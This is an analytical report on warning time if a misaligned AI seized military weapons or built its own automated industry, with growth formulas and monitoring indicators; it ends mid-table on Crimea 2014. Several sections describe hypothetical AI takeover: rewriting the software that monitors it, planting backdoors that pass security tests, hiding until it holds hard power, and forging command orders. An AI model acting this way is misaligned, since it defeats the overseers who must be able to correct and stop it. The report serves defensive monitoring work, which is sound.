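# Warning time when a misaligned AI seizes existing weapons or builds new industrial capacity

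## Two routes to armed force, and what counts as warning

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The main worry about such systems is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for governments, uses that term for AI that operates outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. An AI could bring this about through armed force, either by taking over weapons that armies already own or by building the industry to make its own. Both possibilities are hypothetical, but a government that wants to be able to stop either one still has to choose in advance what to monitor, because it must measure normal levels before it can recognise abnormal ones.

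### Why an AI would need force

An AI could have a use for armed force because people can cut the power to the machines it runs on or blow them up. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, discussed this problem in 2023 in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. Shulman supposes that AI systems have hacked the computers they run on. They can then rewrite the software that monitors, restricts and retrains them, because it runs on the same computers. They still lack hard power, meaning the ability to refuse human interference and enforce that refusal. Their servers "could still be physically destroyed" until they have something that works without humans, or until they control human society. Giant server farms are few and easy to identify, which gives such an AI a reason to stay quiet and let people go on building things for it.

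Shulman expects an AI in a hurry to favour hostile acts that take more knowledge than equipment, such as hacking, stealing cryptocurrency or designing a pathogen. But Shulman points out that stealing tens of billions of dollars would not pay for a nation-scale military. And a pathogen that killed the people who run the power stations would endanger the servers the AI runs on, unless machines could do those people's jobs. The AI therefore eventually needs machines that act in the physical world.

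It is also fair to assume that people can switch off an AI in a few known data centres, but not one that has already spread. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper by Michael Vermeer (2025) for the research institute RAND, considers three options the United States might use, alone and at short notice, against an AI with copies around the globe: high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools that would hunt the rogue system. The first two would do enormous damage to the people using them.

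### Four paths to a coup

The fullest account of how someone might gain armed force through AI is mainly about human plotters. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, examines how one person or a small group could seize a state, and names heads of AI companies, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. It starts from the premise that a coup today needs soldiers who will cooperate, and that fully autonomous weapons would remove that need. A plotter would not have to control the whole army, because a small force can succeed when the rest of the army stays out of it. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

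In one of the four paths Forethought describes, the army buys AI systems that obey a single person even when the order is illegal. This could happen fairly innocently. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and has a legitimate reason to want obedience. It is also hard to specify when a machine should refuse an order, and the army may buy the systems in a hurry during a crisis.

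Another path is through secret loyalties, where weapons appear to serve the army but actually serve someone outside the chain of command. The tampering could happen long before the army sees the product. A company chief could have AI workers hide a loyalty in the next model, each model could pass it on to its successor, and contractors could eventually use those models to design weapons. An inspection at purchase may come too late, because by then the models could be putting great effort into passing the inspection.

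A plotter could also hack weapons that have a sound command structure and no hidden loyalty, disabling some and taking control of others. Forethought argues that it could be possible to break into enough of them at once, because one project's AI might by then design most military systems and reuse much of the same software across them. A handful of flaws could then give access to most of these systems.

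The remaining path is a rapid, secret build-out of military force, which does not require the army to have deployed any autonomous weapons. The plotters have exclusive access to AI that can do military research, and automated factories build the weapons it designs without workers who might reveal the plot. A head of state might abuse procurement rules to assemble a personal guard this way. Forethought thinks the head of a company would be more likely to build a dominant civilian industry first and convert it to military use when challenged than to build an army directly.

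Flawed command, secret loyalties and hacking make up the **seizure route**, which means gaining armed force by taking control of weapons and forces that already exist. The build-out is the **buildup route**, which means gaining armed force by creating new factories, robots, power supplies and weapons.

Most of these routes are also open to an AI acting for itself. Hacking works the same way whoever is behind it. Secret loyalties also carry over, with the AI's own hidden goals in place of a hidden master. So does the build-out, although the factories' owners may be sincere about their purpose. A flawed command structure would help an AI less directly because it gives power to a human officeholder, so the AI would have to forge that person's orders or influence them through advice. Forethought's list of suspects does not carry over, and a warning system that watched only for ambitious people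 would miss an AI with no human accomplice. Human plotters might also stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, and might hold power for a while before those systems took it for themselves. This would look like a human plot to outsiders until very late.

Today's systems are some way from either route. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from August, reports that AI systems use limited abilities to undermine human control in certain scenarios, but describes this as evidence of component capabilities, not of full loss of control. In the same month, US Army soldiers at Fort Bragg were still testing how unmanned systems could help troops breach obstacles (Oliverio, 2026, *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*). In November, the United States and Russia looked set to oppose even opening talks on binding rules for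 autonomous weapons (Le Poidevin, 2026, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*).

### Warning time and its parts

A leaking pipe under a bathroom floor illustrates the vocabulary. Suppose that after twelve weeks the joists can't be saved and the ceiling below will collapse whatever anyone does. The water meter has been turning too fast since the first day, but the owner reads it only every four weeks. The reading at week four is high, but the owner blames the garden hose. The reading at week eight is high again, and because the hose has been off all month, the owner realizes there is a leak.

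**Warning time** is the time between the first detectable sign and the moment when opposition can no longer succeed, here twelve weeks. The **response window** is the part of the warning time left for action once someone has recognised the threat. It equals the warning time minus the delay in recording the sign and the delay in understanding it:

12 weeks − 4 weeks − 4 weeks = 4 weeks

If the plumber cannot come for five weeks, the ceiling will collapse even though the owner noticed the leak, understood it and called for help. The collapse might come a week or two after the joists are past saving, so the most noticeable event happens after the warning time has ended.

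A **signature** is a physical or documentary trace that an activity leaves. A water leak leaves a damp patch, a faint hiss and a larger water bill; a factory leaves heat, power draw and purchase records. An **indicator** is a signature that someone regularly measures to watch for a particular threat. Water use is an indicator if a homeowner reads the meter to check for leaks. The **baseline** is an indicator's normal level and growth, which observers use to judge anomalies. Filling a swimming pool raises a household's water use above normal, so that month doesn't provide a useful baseline.

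An indicator is useful only if people agree on what it counts. The number of autonomous weapons in service is an obvious candidate for the seizure route, since it limits how much an AI could seize. But there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, as Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, so two agencies could count the same arsenal and publish different totals.

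### Four meanings of "observable"

People who disagree about whether an AI takeover would be observable are often using the word differently. It can mean any of the following:

1. **A trace exists.** The meter turns whether or not anyone looks at it. A factory draws power, and a break-in may alter files. Traces in software are the more fragile kind, because an intruder who controls a computer may be able to rewrite its logs.
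2. **Someone records it.** An electricity company knows how much power each of its customers uses. An agency responsible for warning knows only if it has arranged to receive the figures.
3. **Someone understands it.** RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise put participants in the role of a US National Security Council committee facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The attack was the reason for the meeting, and proper attribution of it still emerged as a key need. Speed makes this harder. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI may pick military targets faster than humans can authenticate them, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.
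4. **Someone can act on it.** A tenant who hears the leak may have no key to the stopcock. Forethought observes that complex antitrust suits often take years, and that US law permits a monopoly that has not behaved anti-competitively. Officials could therefore watch a company's industrial power grow, understand where it might lead, and have no lawful means of stopping it in time.

Satellite photographs of a new factory show that it left a trace and that someone recorded it. They may not show much about what the factory is for, and they don't show who has the authority to close it.

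### The usual contrast and two complications

Forethought says that raising a significant military force today is "inherently slow and visible", because it takes many people a long time, and others would notice a private army and shut it down well before it could challenge a national one. Seizing existing weapons could instead be abrupt and conspicuous. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, combat robots surround the White House on the orders of Nathan Reeves, the head of a national AI project, and the generals find that they cannot countermand his orders. If this contrast held, a designer could put most of the instruments on the buildup route, where there would be time to use them.

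Forethought does not expect the present situation to last. It argues that AI from a single project could contribute more thinking to military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and that automated factories would make secrecy far easier. Building new industrial capacity may therefore not be slow.

Preparation for a seizure may go unnoticed. Long before the robots reach the White House, Reeves has replaced the project's human researchers with AI systems, and those systems have planted a backdoor in every later model. Security tests miss it, and the army buys the drones, tanks and communication networks. By the time anyone sees something wrong, the outcome is largely settled. Shulman makes the same point about an AI with no human master, telling Patel that people can lose hard power "without us knowing it" while cheerful reports keep arriving. If that is right, the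 visible seizure comes too late to serve as a warning, and any useful warning has to come from traces of the tampering.

A visible buildup may look legitimate. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its own workforce, raises trillions of dollars and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. The government objects only that the company is a monopoly. When it tries to break the company up, the chief executive orders the robots to manufacture tiny drones and uses them against key officials. Until that order, an inspector could have visited every building and found only authorised growth, meaning industrial expansion that owners, investors or governments have approved for their own reasons. Forethought also mentions, without judging how likely it is, a company that outgrows the state and buys control of most of a country's resources, perhaps without breaking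 any law.

The two complications can occur together. Shulman describes rival powers that distrust one another and authorise robot industries, then robot armies, for fear of falling behind. AI systems that had already subverted the controls on them would only have to wait. The takeover might then consist of a largely automated military disobeying its government's order. By the definitions above this is a seizure, since the weapons already exist and belong to a state. Yet almost everything an outsider could have seen beforehand was government-approved construction.

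## Calculating how much warning each route gives

A designer can work out a time budget by dividing each route into stages. Recognition, decision and action all have to fit within the warning time.

| Stage | Buildup route | Seizure route |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The AI raises money, orders machinery and finds sites, perhaps through people who think they work for an ordinary company | The AI plants flaws in weapons software or collects the credentials that control it |
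| First sign | Capacity becomes large enough for someone to detect | An auditor could find the tampering; failing that, the attack itself |
| Recognition | Analysts realise that the factories serve a purpose their owners never approved | Investigators realise that a fault is deliberate |
| Decision | Officials argue about closing a profitable industry while it keeps growing | Commanders argue about grounding weapons they may need |
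| Action | Officials cut power, stop deliveries and shut sites | Crews disconnect, disable or rebuild the weapons |
| Point of no return | The AI has enough capacity to defeat anyone who tries to stop it | The AI can hold the weapons and keep them running |

### A formula for the buildup

Suppose that a hostile industry grows exponentially. Call its doubling time T, its capacity when someone detects it D, and the capacity at which resistance fails M. After t months its capacity is

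D × 2^(t/T)

The warning time W is the value of t at which this reaches M. That means 2^(W/T) = M/D, and therefore

W = T × log2(M/D)

The logarithm is the number of times D has to double to reach M. If detection comes at 1% of M, the industry must grow a hundredfold, which takes 6.64 doublings. The warning time is then about 80 months if the industry doubles every 12 months, or 6.6 months if it doubles every month. Nuclear inspectors make a related calculation when they estimate breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough material for one bomb.

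If officials deliberate for L months, the industry's capacity grows by a factor of 2^(L/T). If T is 12 months, a year's delay doubles capacity from 1% of M to 2%, leaving 68 months before it reaches M. If T is one month, capacity grows by a factor of 4,096 over the same year, to about 41 times M, and resistance becomes hopeless a little over halfway through.

The formula can also be used to calculate how late officials can recognise the threat and still act in time. Suppose they need 12 months to decide and six more to act, and that M is a million robots. They would have to recognise the threat by the time there were 350,000 robots if the number doubles every year, or four robots if it doubles every month.

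Even large improvements in sensors add only a few doubling times of warning. Halving D adds one doubling time, and detecting the industry at a tenth of the size adds 3.3. Those 3.3 doubling times are 40 months if T is a year, but only 3.3 months if T is a month, which is less time than many governments need to agree on a response.

M is the hardest quantity to estimate because it depends on who is resisting. Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* considers whether an economy twice the size of its rival's could gain the equivalent of a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. A coup in one country might take far less. The logarithm again limits the effect of errors, so an estimate of M that is ten times too high overstates the warning by only 3.3 doublings.

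M can also move. If the defenders' industry grows as well, with a doubling time U, the formula becomes

W = log2(M/D) ÷ (1/T − 1/U)

where M is its value at the moment of detection. With T at 12 months and U at 24, warning time doubles from 80 months to about 160. If both sides double at the same speed, the AI never catches up. The same arithmetic works against defenders who start late. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production.

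### How fast an automated industry could double

Nobody has yet built an industry that reproduces itself without human workers, so T has to be estimated. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the growth into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. More productive workers, better-run firms and an influx of people from office jobs could together raise physical output about tenfold, but only once. In the second, robots replace the workers, and because robots can make more robots, output can keep doubling. In the third, very small machines (nanotechnology) do the building. Smaller things generally take less time to make, so output could double even faster.

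Forethought uses two methods to estimate a doubling time of about a year at the start of the second stage. One compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, US manufacturing produced about $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of buildings and equipment. If all of that value were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Very capable AI management might make the factories two to four times as productive, which would reduce the doubling time to a year or less.

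The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A US manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, as well as the best workers do, might be worth six ordinary labourers, or $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that cost includes only a rented share of an existing factory, and an industry that doubled every five months would have to build new factories in weeks. Forethought therefore lengthens the estimate to one to two years, then shortens it to about a year because AI would replace the paid human thinking that goes into building a robot.

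These estimates are rough, as the note says. Its main text gives the time for the first doubling as on the order of a year, while its appendix ends with "a few years". For comparison, the most recent doubling in the number of robots worldwide took six years.

Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses much more detailed data. US government input-output tables record what each of 398 sectors buys from the others. Binder combines them with figures on how much equipment each sector needs and how fast it wears out, and looks for the mix of sectors that can grow fastest if the economy reinvests everything it makes. In symbols,

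x = Ax + Rx + gBx

Here x is the list of every sector's output. This output must cover the materials that production uses up (Ax), replacements for worn-out equipment (Rx), and the new equipment needed to grow at rate g (gBx). The largest workable g is called the Von Neumann growth rate, and the doubling time is 0.69/g.

If labour were free and factories kept today's hours, g would be 0.61 a year, and the economy would double in 1.1 years. Binder then adds the cost of robots and computers, more expensive mining and energy, and construction delays. With these included, the economy would double in 14 months on wartime hours and in nine months if it ran nonstop. If people consumed part of the output, those doubling times would be about 2.2 and 1.2 years. Robot prices have surprisingly little effect. Even if robots cost ten times the assumed $30,000 and replacing workers took ten times as much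 computing, the economy would double in about two years at today's hours, before the allowances for mining and delays.

This is the speed of an economy that already has the right mix of industries, but today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after full automation, then two more to double again. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. An agency that measured only electricity would get a much longer T than one that counted robots, and might conclude that it had plenty of time.

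### What could shorten or lengthen the doubling time

The formula treats T as fixed, but manufacturers usually get better with practice. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) assumes that robots get 20% cheaper with each doubling of production, as solar energy did. At that rate, the price halves after about three doublings. Forethought reasons that robots that are half as hard to make will multiply twice as fast, and expects this after one to five doublings.

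Warning time is considerably shorter if the doubling time, T, shrinks as growth continues. In the 80-month example, if T halves after every third doubling, the first three doublings take 36 months, the next three take 18, and the remainder takes about two, for a total of 56 months. If T halves after every doubling, the total is 24 months. A designer who measures T once and treats it as a constant will overestimate the warning time.

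Forethought uses biology to estimate the limit on how fast machines could copy themselves. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so machines that copy themselves in days or weeks may be physically possible. The one-month case above falls within this range. It would require technology well beyond that of today's factories, and would come late in an industrial explosion, if at all.

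Construction time is the main limit on robot production at the start. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that building a new plant takes six to nine months in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Refitting a US car plant takes six to ten months. Parts also limit production. A humanoid robot needs precision reducers, the gear units that let a small motor move a heavy limb, and the world's current supply would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think humanoid output could plausibly reach five to ten million a year by the end of 2030. They assume ordinary human managers and workers, so AI managers and robot builders might increase production faster.

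Weapons production has doubled in less than a year without robots. By Denain and Rivière's figures, US fighter output grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, doubling about every eight months. But fighters were one product in a huge economy that could divert workers and materials to them. The United States had to build its synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing, which took four years.

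Other limits might slow growth without ending it. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, and a switch to solar and nuclear power would make doubling times closer to two years than one. Some jobs may also be hard to automate. If humans still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of people. Twentyfold growth is 4.3 of the 6.6 doublings in the worked example, so this bottleneck might come too late to help much. Governments could also ban the expansion, although Binder doubts that every country would.

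### The case that it will take decades

Binder's calculation assumes that AI can do all the work. One objection, made in a note introducing a repost of the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), is that this kind of analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little information about how likely it is.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes the fullest case for a long wait in Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate published in the magazine Asterisk. He and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, discuss self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough mines, factories and robots to keep growing even if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Her earlier Cotra (2026), *Self-sufficient AI*, was slightly less firm, calling it plausible within five to ten years.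 Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's pessimism comes from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, Lee saw sidewalk delivery robots working well at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects the trouble was reliability, the labour needed for maintenance, and thin profits. Humanoid robots would have the same problems and also need far better hands. If an elbow motor wears out after a week, nobody will want the robot, however cleverly it moves. For most tasks, a simpler machine can do 90% of the work while a person does the rest, so factories have little reason to replace that person.

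Lee also worries about knowledge nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

Cotra replies that robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies, and that AI is improving the brains. Chip factories are a bottleneck for AI companies, so there is a financial incentive to train AI in the skills Lee describes. A sufficiently capable AI could also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error. Cotra adds that superintelligent AI might skip humanoid robots and develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that something like this could happen but thinks it might take decades.

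They disagree less about T than these forecasts suggest. Lee expects 10 to 20 years between a fully capable prototype and 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Going from 50,000 robots to 100 million takes 11 doublings, so over that period the number would double every 11 to 22 months, which is close to the estimates from Forethought and Binder. Lee also agrees that growth becomes fairly predictable once manufacturing of a good design is under way. They mostly disagree about when a robot worth producing at that scale will exist. If Lee is right, governments have longer to install instruments and measure baselines, but they don't get a longer warning once the growth begins.

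Full self-sufficiency may also be the wrong place to set M. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently keep AI systems running. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI could get by with a small group it had coerced or recruited. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though it would need many more than a few thousand. An AI might therefore reach M while it still needed human workers.

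### What robot makers are producing now

Lee said in the debate that a rapid takeoff in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that Lee was wrong. The number has since risen very fast. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) forecast 38,000 shipments a year by 2030. Manufacturers passed that figure in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research data in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) now forecasts more than 510,000 a year by 2030, with growth of nearly 95% a year, a doubling roughly every 12 months.

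But Lee also wanted to see cost and repairability improve, and shipment counts don't measure either. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) found that more than 60% of the robots went into entertainment, research and collecting training data, and only 13% went into manufacturing. The doubling estimates require robots to help make other machines, and most of these robots are not yet doing so.

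Counts of humanoid robots for the first half of 2026 disagree. Counterpoint Research gives just over 22,000 worldwide, and TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) cites an industry official's figure of more than 40,000 for China alone. If two agencies' counts differ by a factor of two, their estimates of the remaining warning time will differ by one doubling time.

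Short-term growth in a new product is an even worse guide. The Chinese company PrimeBOT finished its 5,000th robot on 25 October 2026 and its 10,000th two weeks later, as Zhang (2026) reported in *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. At a steady 5,000 robots a fortnight, the total would take four weeks to double again and eight weeks to double after that. The formula does not apply to steady output, so the 14-day doubling does not imply a warning time of three months.

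More established products grow much more slowly. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) reports that the stock of industrial robots grew 9% in 2025, to five million. At that rate it doubles in about eight years. The table applies the formula to this and several of the other doubling times.

| What is doubling | Doubling time | Warning time if detection comes at 1% of M |
|---|---|---|
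| Stock of industrial robots, at the 2025 rate (IFR) | 8 years | 53 years |
| Automated economy on wartime hours, with some output consumed (*The AI Industrial Explosion*) | 2.2 years | 15 years |
| The same economy, with everything reinvested | 14 months | 8 years |
| Automated economy that never stops, with everything reinvested | 9 months | 5 years |
| Humanoid robot output, 2022 to 2025 (Denain and Rivière) | 6 months | 3.3 years |
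| Machines that multiply as fast as rats (Forethought) | 6 weeks | 9 months |

Denain and Rivière themselves call the humanoid trend anomalous because it starts from so few robots. The middle rows are the most relevant to an early buildup, and they leave years of warning, which is useful only if someone can tell that the industry is hostile when it is at 1% of M.

### Why a seizure needs a different sum

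The formula applies to something that grows from D to M, but in a seizure the weapons already exist. If an army's drones all share one flaw, an AI could go from controlling none of them to controlling all of them within a day. When the attack is the first thing anyone detects, D may already equal M. The ratio M/D is then one and its logarithm is zero, so there is no warning, whatever the value of T.

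It makes more sense to add two periods:

W = P + A

P is the time from the first detectable trace of preparation to the attack. A is the time from the attack until defenders can no longer reverse it. Suppose an AI plants a flaw in a weapons design program and uses it 30 months later. Defenders then have ten days before the AI secures the depots and repair crews. If an auditor finds the flaw in month 12, the response window is 18 months and ten days. If nobody finds it before the attack, the window is at most ten days. The flaw may look the same in month 29 as it did in month one, whereas an industrial buildup probably gets easier to spot each time it doubles.

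Repeated audits improve the odds of finding a flaw only if they differ from one another. Thirty monthly audits, each with an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, would catch it 79% of the time. If all 30 used the same method, and that method couldn't detect the flaw, none of them would find it.

The AI also chooses when P ends. If it notices the investigation, it can attack early, perhaps with fewer weapons than it wanted. An AI whose factories have reached only 2% of M would lose if it attacked early.

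The length of A depends on what the defenders can still do and what the AI still needs from people. Past coups and mutinies give some idea of how quickly defenders respond. Seized weapons need fuel, ammunition and repairs, and *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* points out that the AI's own hardware still depends on human maintenance. A gets shorter as robots take over that maintenance, so progress on the buildup route makes a seizure harder to reverse even if the AI never builds a weapon of its own.

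The formula is useful on the seizure route only for estimating when a seizure would become decisive. Suppose an army has 2,000 autonomous weapons and doubles its stock every 18 months, and an AI would need 64,000 to defeat everyone else. The stock would reach 64,000 after five doublings, which take seven and a half years. The army has that long to secure the software, or less if it buys weapons faster.

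## What can be seen before and during a seizure of weapons

People will probably notice when seized weapons start moving or firing. Earlier warning has to come from signs of preparation or, if nobody finds any, from the **exposure** of the forces, meaning how much armed force an intruder would gain by succeeding once. Exposure depends on how many weapons can act without human crews, how many share a supplier or software, and who can countermand an order. Governments decide all of this, so they can measure exposure before an attack.

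### Weapons that need no crew

A tank's crew could refuse to cooperate with an AI that broke into the tank's computers, but an uncrewed vehicle has nobody aboard to refuse. Most of the public evidence on how many uncrewed weapons exist is about spending. DefenseScoop (2026), a news site on military technology, reported in April that the Pentagon was requesting $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics (supplying troops under attack) in the 2027 fiscal year. That is roughly four times the $13.4 billion it sought for autonomous systems a year earlier, although the newer category is somewhat wider.

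The budget of one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would grow much faster than that, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion (about 240 times as much), according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). An analyst who used that budget line as an indicator would mostly be measuring which office holds the money.

Spending is also a poor guide to how many weapons arrive. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, cites a Washington Times review that concluded only hundreds seemed to be in the field by the deadline. The Pentagon keeps the exact figure secret. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon has also disclosed little about which weapons have been reviewed under Directive 3000.09, its policy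 on autonomy in weapons. Outsiders therefore know roughly how fast spending is growing, but not how many weapons the Pentagon has.

Officials with access to the secret figures would still have to decide which weapons to count. The original 2012 directive, as summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition excludes remotely piloted drones, but an AI that replaced the pilot would still gain a weapon. A count of exposed weapons should therefore include both autonomous and remotely piloted ones.

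### Shared suppliers and shared software

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". The memorandum, signed by President Trump in June, gives agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so they can quickly adopt models from several companies. But it also tells agencies to share AI technologies across many missions where possible. Sharing saves money, though a flaw in one tool can then affect every mission that uses it.

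A July 2026 Department of War memo, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, also makes one manager responsible for a range of uncrewed vehicles and for the software that lets them navigate and swarm. The manager coordinates standards for data, communications and interfaces as well. Systems can share these standards without sharing code, just as phones from rival makers can call each other while running different software. None of these documents gives the number of weapons that depend on the same model or the same code, which is the most important figure here.

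The size of the largest group of weapons with a common weakness is a better indicator than the number of suppliers. Suppose an army buys 400 drones from each of five companies, and four of the companies build on the same AI model. A single flaw in that model could affect 1,600 of the army's 2,000 drones. Forethought recommends buying military AI from several providers, but this would protect an army much less if all of them had used the same AI to write their software.

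### Who can countermand an order

The United States plans to put its scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the defence secretary can delegate existing authority if Congress does not pass the necessary law. Anyone who waits for a vote before updating the exposure figures might miss the change.

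A single headquarters could keep one list of exposed weapons, which would help in measuring exposure. It would also give an AI that could forge the headquarters' orders access to more weapons. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each military service will set up its own component of the command. These components would reduce exposure only if their officers could check an order from headquarters and block it.

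The Department of War summarises the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 as requiring designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A Senate committee's draft defence bill is more concrete and would require that operators have a way to intervene or shut a system down, a fail-safe that restores manual control, and enough data to see what the system is doing. It would also bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from choosing nuclear targets. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its own version, but the Senate's had cleared only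 the committee.

A stop button is useless against a misaligned AI if its signal passes through that AI's own software. Monitoring should therefore track how many weapons people can stop without using that software, and when they last tested this.

The June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or substantially alter an AI system that the armed forces rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* notes that a company could not withdraw a model on its own, even if it had safety concerns. The Pentagon had earlier blacklisted the AI company Anthropic for refusing to allow its models to be used in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The rule makes it harder for a company's chief executive to disable systems the armed forces depend on. But a developer who discovered that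 its model was misaligned would have to persuade officials before acting, which would use up part of the response window.

Few people are available to check any of this. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports congressional auditors' finding that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Under the Senate draft, the Pentagon's operational testing office would check that autonomous weapons work as expected, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

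### How long intruders go unnoticed

Preparation for a seizure might involve breaking into the networks where people design, update or command weapons. Companies that investigate ordinary break-ins publish figures on **dwell time**, the time between an intruder's arrival and discovery. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on investigations in 2025 by Google-owned Mandiant, gives a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days. In at least half of those espionage cases, an intruder who needed two months to prepare would have finished before anyone noticed.

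The median was also 122 days for North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs. They are a closer parallel to an AI that an army has bought and installed, because their employers gave them access.

Finding an intruder does not necessarily end the preparation. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, malware that gives intruders a hidden way back in, the intruder stayed for an average of 393 days. Organisations commonly keep activity logs for 90 days, so in an average case the records of the first 303 days would be gone, and investigators could not tell how the intruder got in or what it did for most of its stay. Kutscher (2026) adds in *M-Trends 2026* that this malware routinely survives standard clean-up and restarts. An army that found something similar in its weapons software might have to suspect every system the intruder could have reached, perhaps for months.

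These figures cover only break-ins that somebody found and asked Mandiant to investigate. They leave out intruders who are still hidden, so the true dwell time for skilled intruders could be much longer. In 14% of the investigations, the victims learned of the break-in from the attackers themselves, usually because the attackers wanted a ransom. An AI preparing to seize weapons would have no reason to reveal itself this way.

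The victims were mostly businesses, and military networks may be better or worse at catching intruders. Dwell time measures only how long an intruder was present, and a flaw planted in a weapon's software could remain for years after the intruder has left. The attackers were human, though some used AI tools. Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

### Telling an attack from a fault

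An operator may notice within seconds that a weapon is not working as intended without knowing why. The 2012 directive lists human error, malfunctions, poor communications, coding errors and enemy cyberattack among the possible causes of failure. The White House memorandum defines AI incident response to cover both technical malfunctions and attacks, which is sensible because the same team can start work before it knows which has occurred.

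Knowing how often weapons normally fail would help analysts notice a seizure. If an army usually loses contact with two of its 2,000 drones a day, losing 40 in one morning is abnormal. The Senate draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, from which analysts could calculate the normal rate. But a bad software update could also disable 40 drones in a morning. The more software the weapons share, the harder it is to tell an attack from a bug, because either can affect many weapons at once.

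The weapons' next actions may show whether they have malfunctioned or been seized. Faulty drones would mostly crash, drift or stay where they are, whereas drones that surround an ammunition depot and protect one another are following a plan. The plan could be that of a foreign state, mutinous officers or an AI, and the army would respond differently to each. It could jam a foreign state's signals or arrest the officers, but neither would stop an AI running inside its own command network.

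### Crimea, February and March 2014

Russia's seizure of Crimea shows how long it can take to attribute a seizure after noticing it. Protesters drove Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, from power on 22 February 2014, and Russian special forces and airborne troops began leaving their bases that day and the next. *Lessons from Russia's Operations in Crimea and Eastern Ukraine*, a RAND study by Kofman, Migacheva and colleagues (2017), dates the first tangible sign of intervention to 24 February, when Russian naval infantry drove armoured carriers into a square in Sevastopol, violating Russia's basing agreement.

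| Date | What people could see | What Russian officials said |
|---|---|---|
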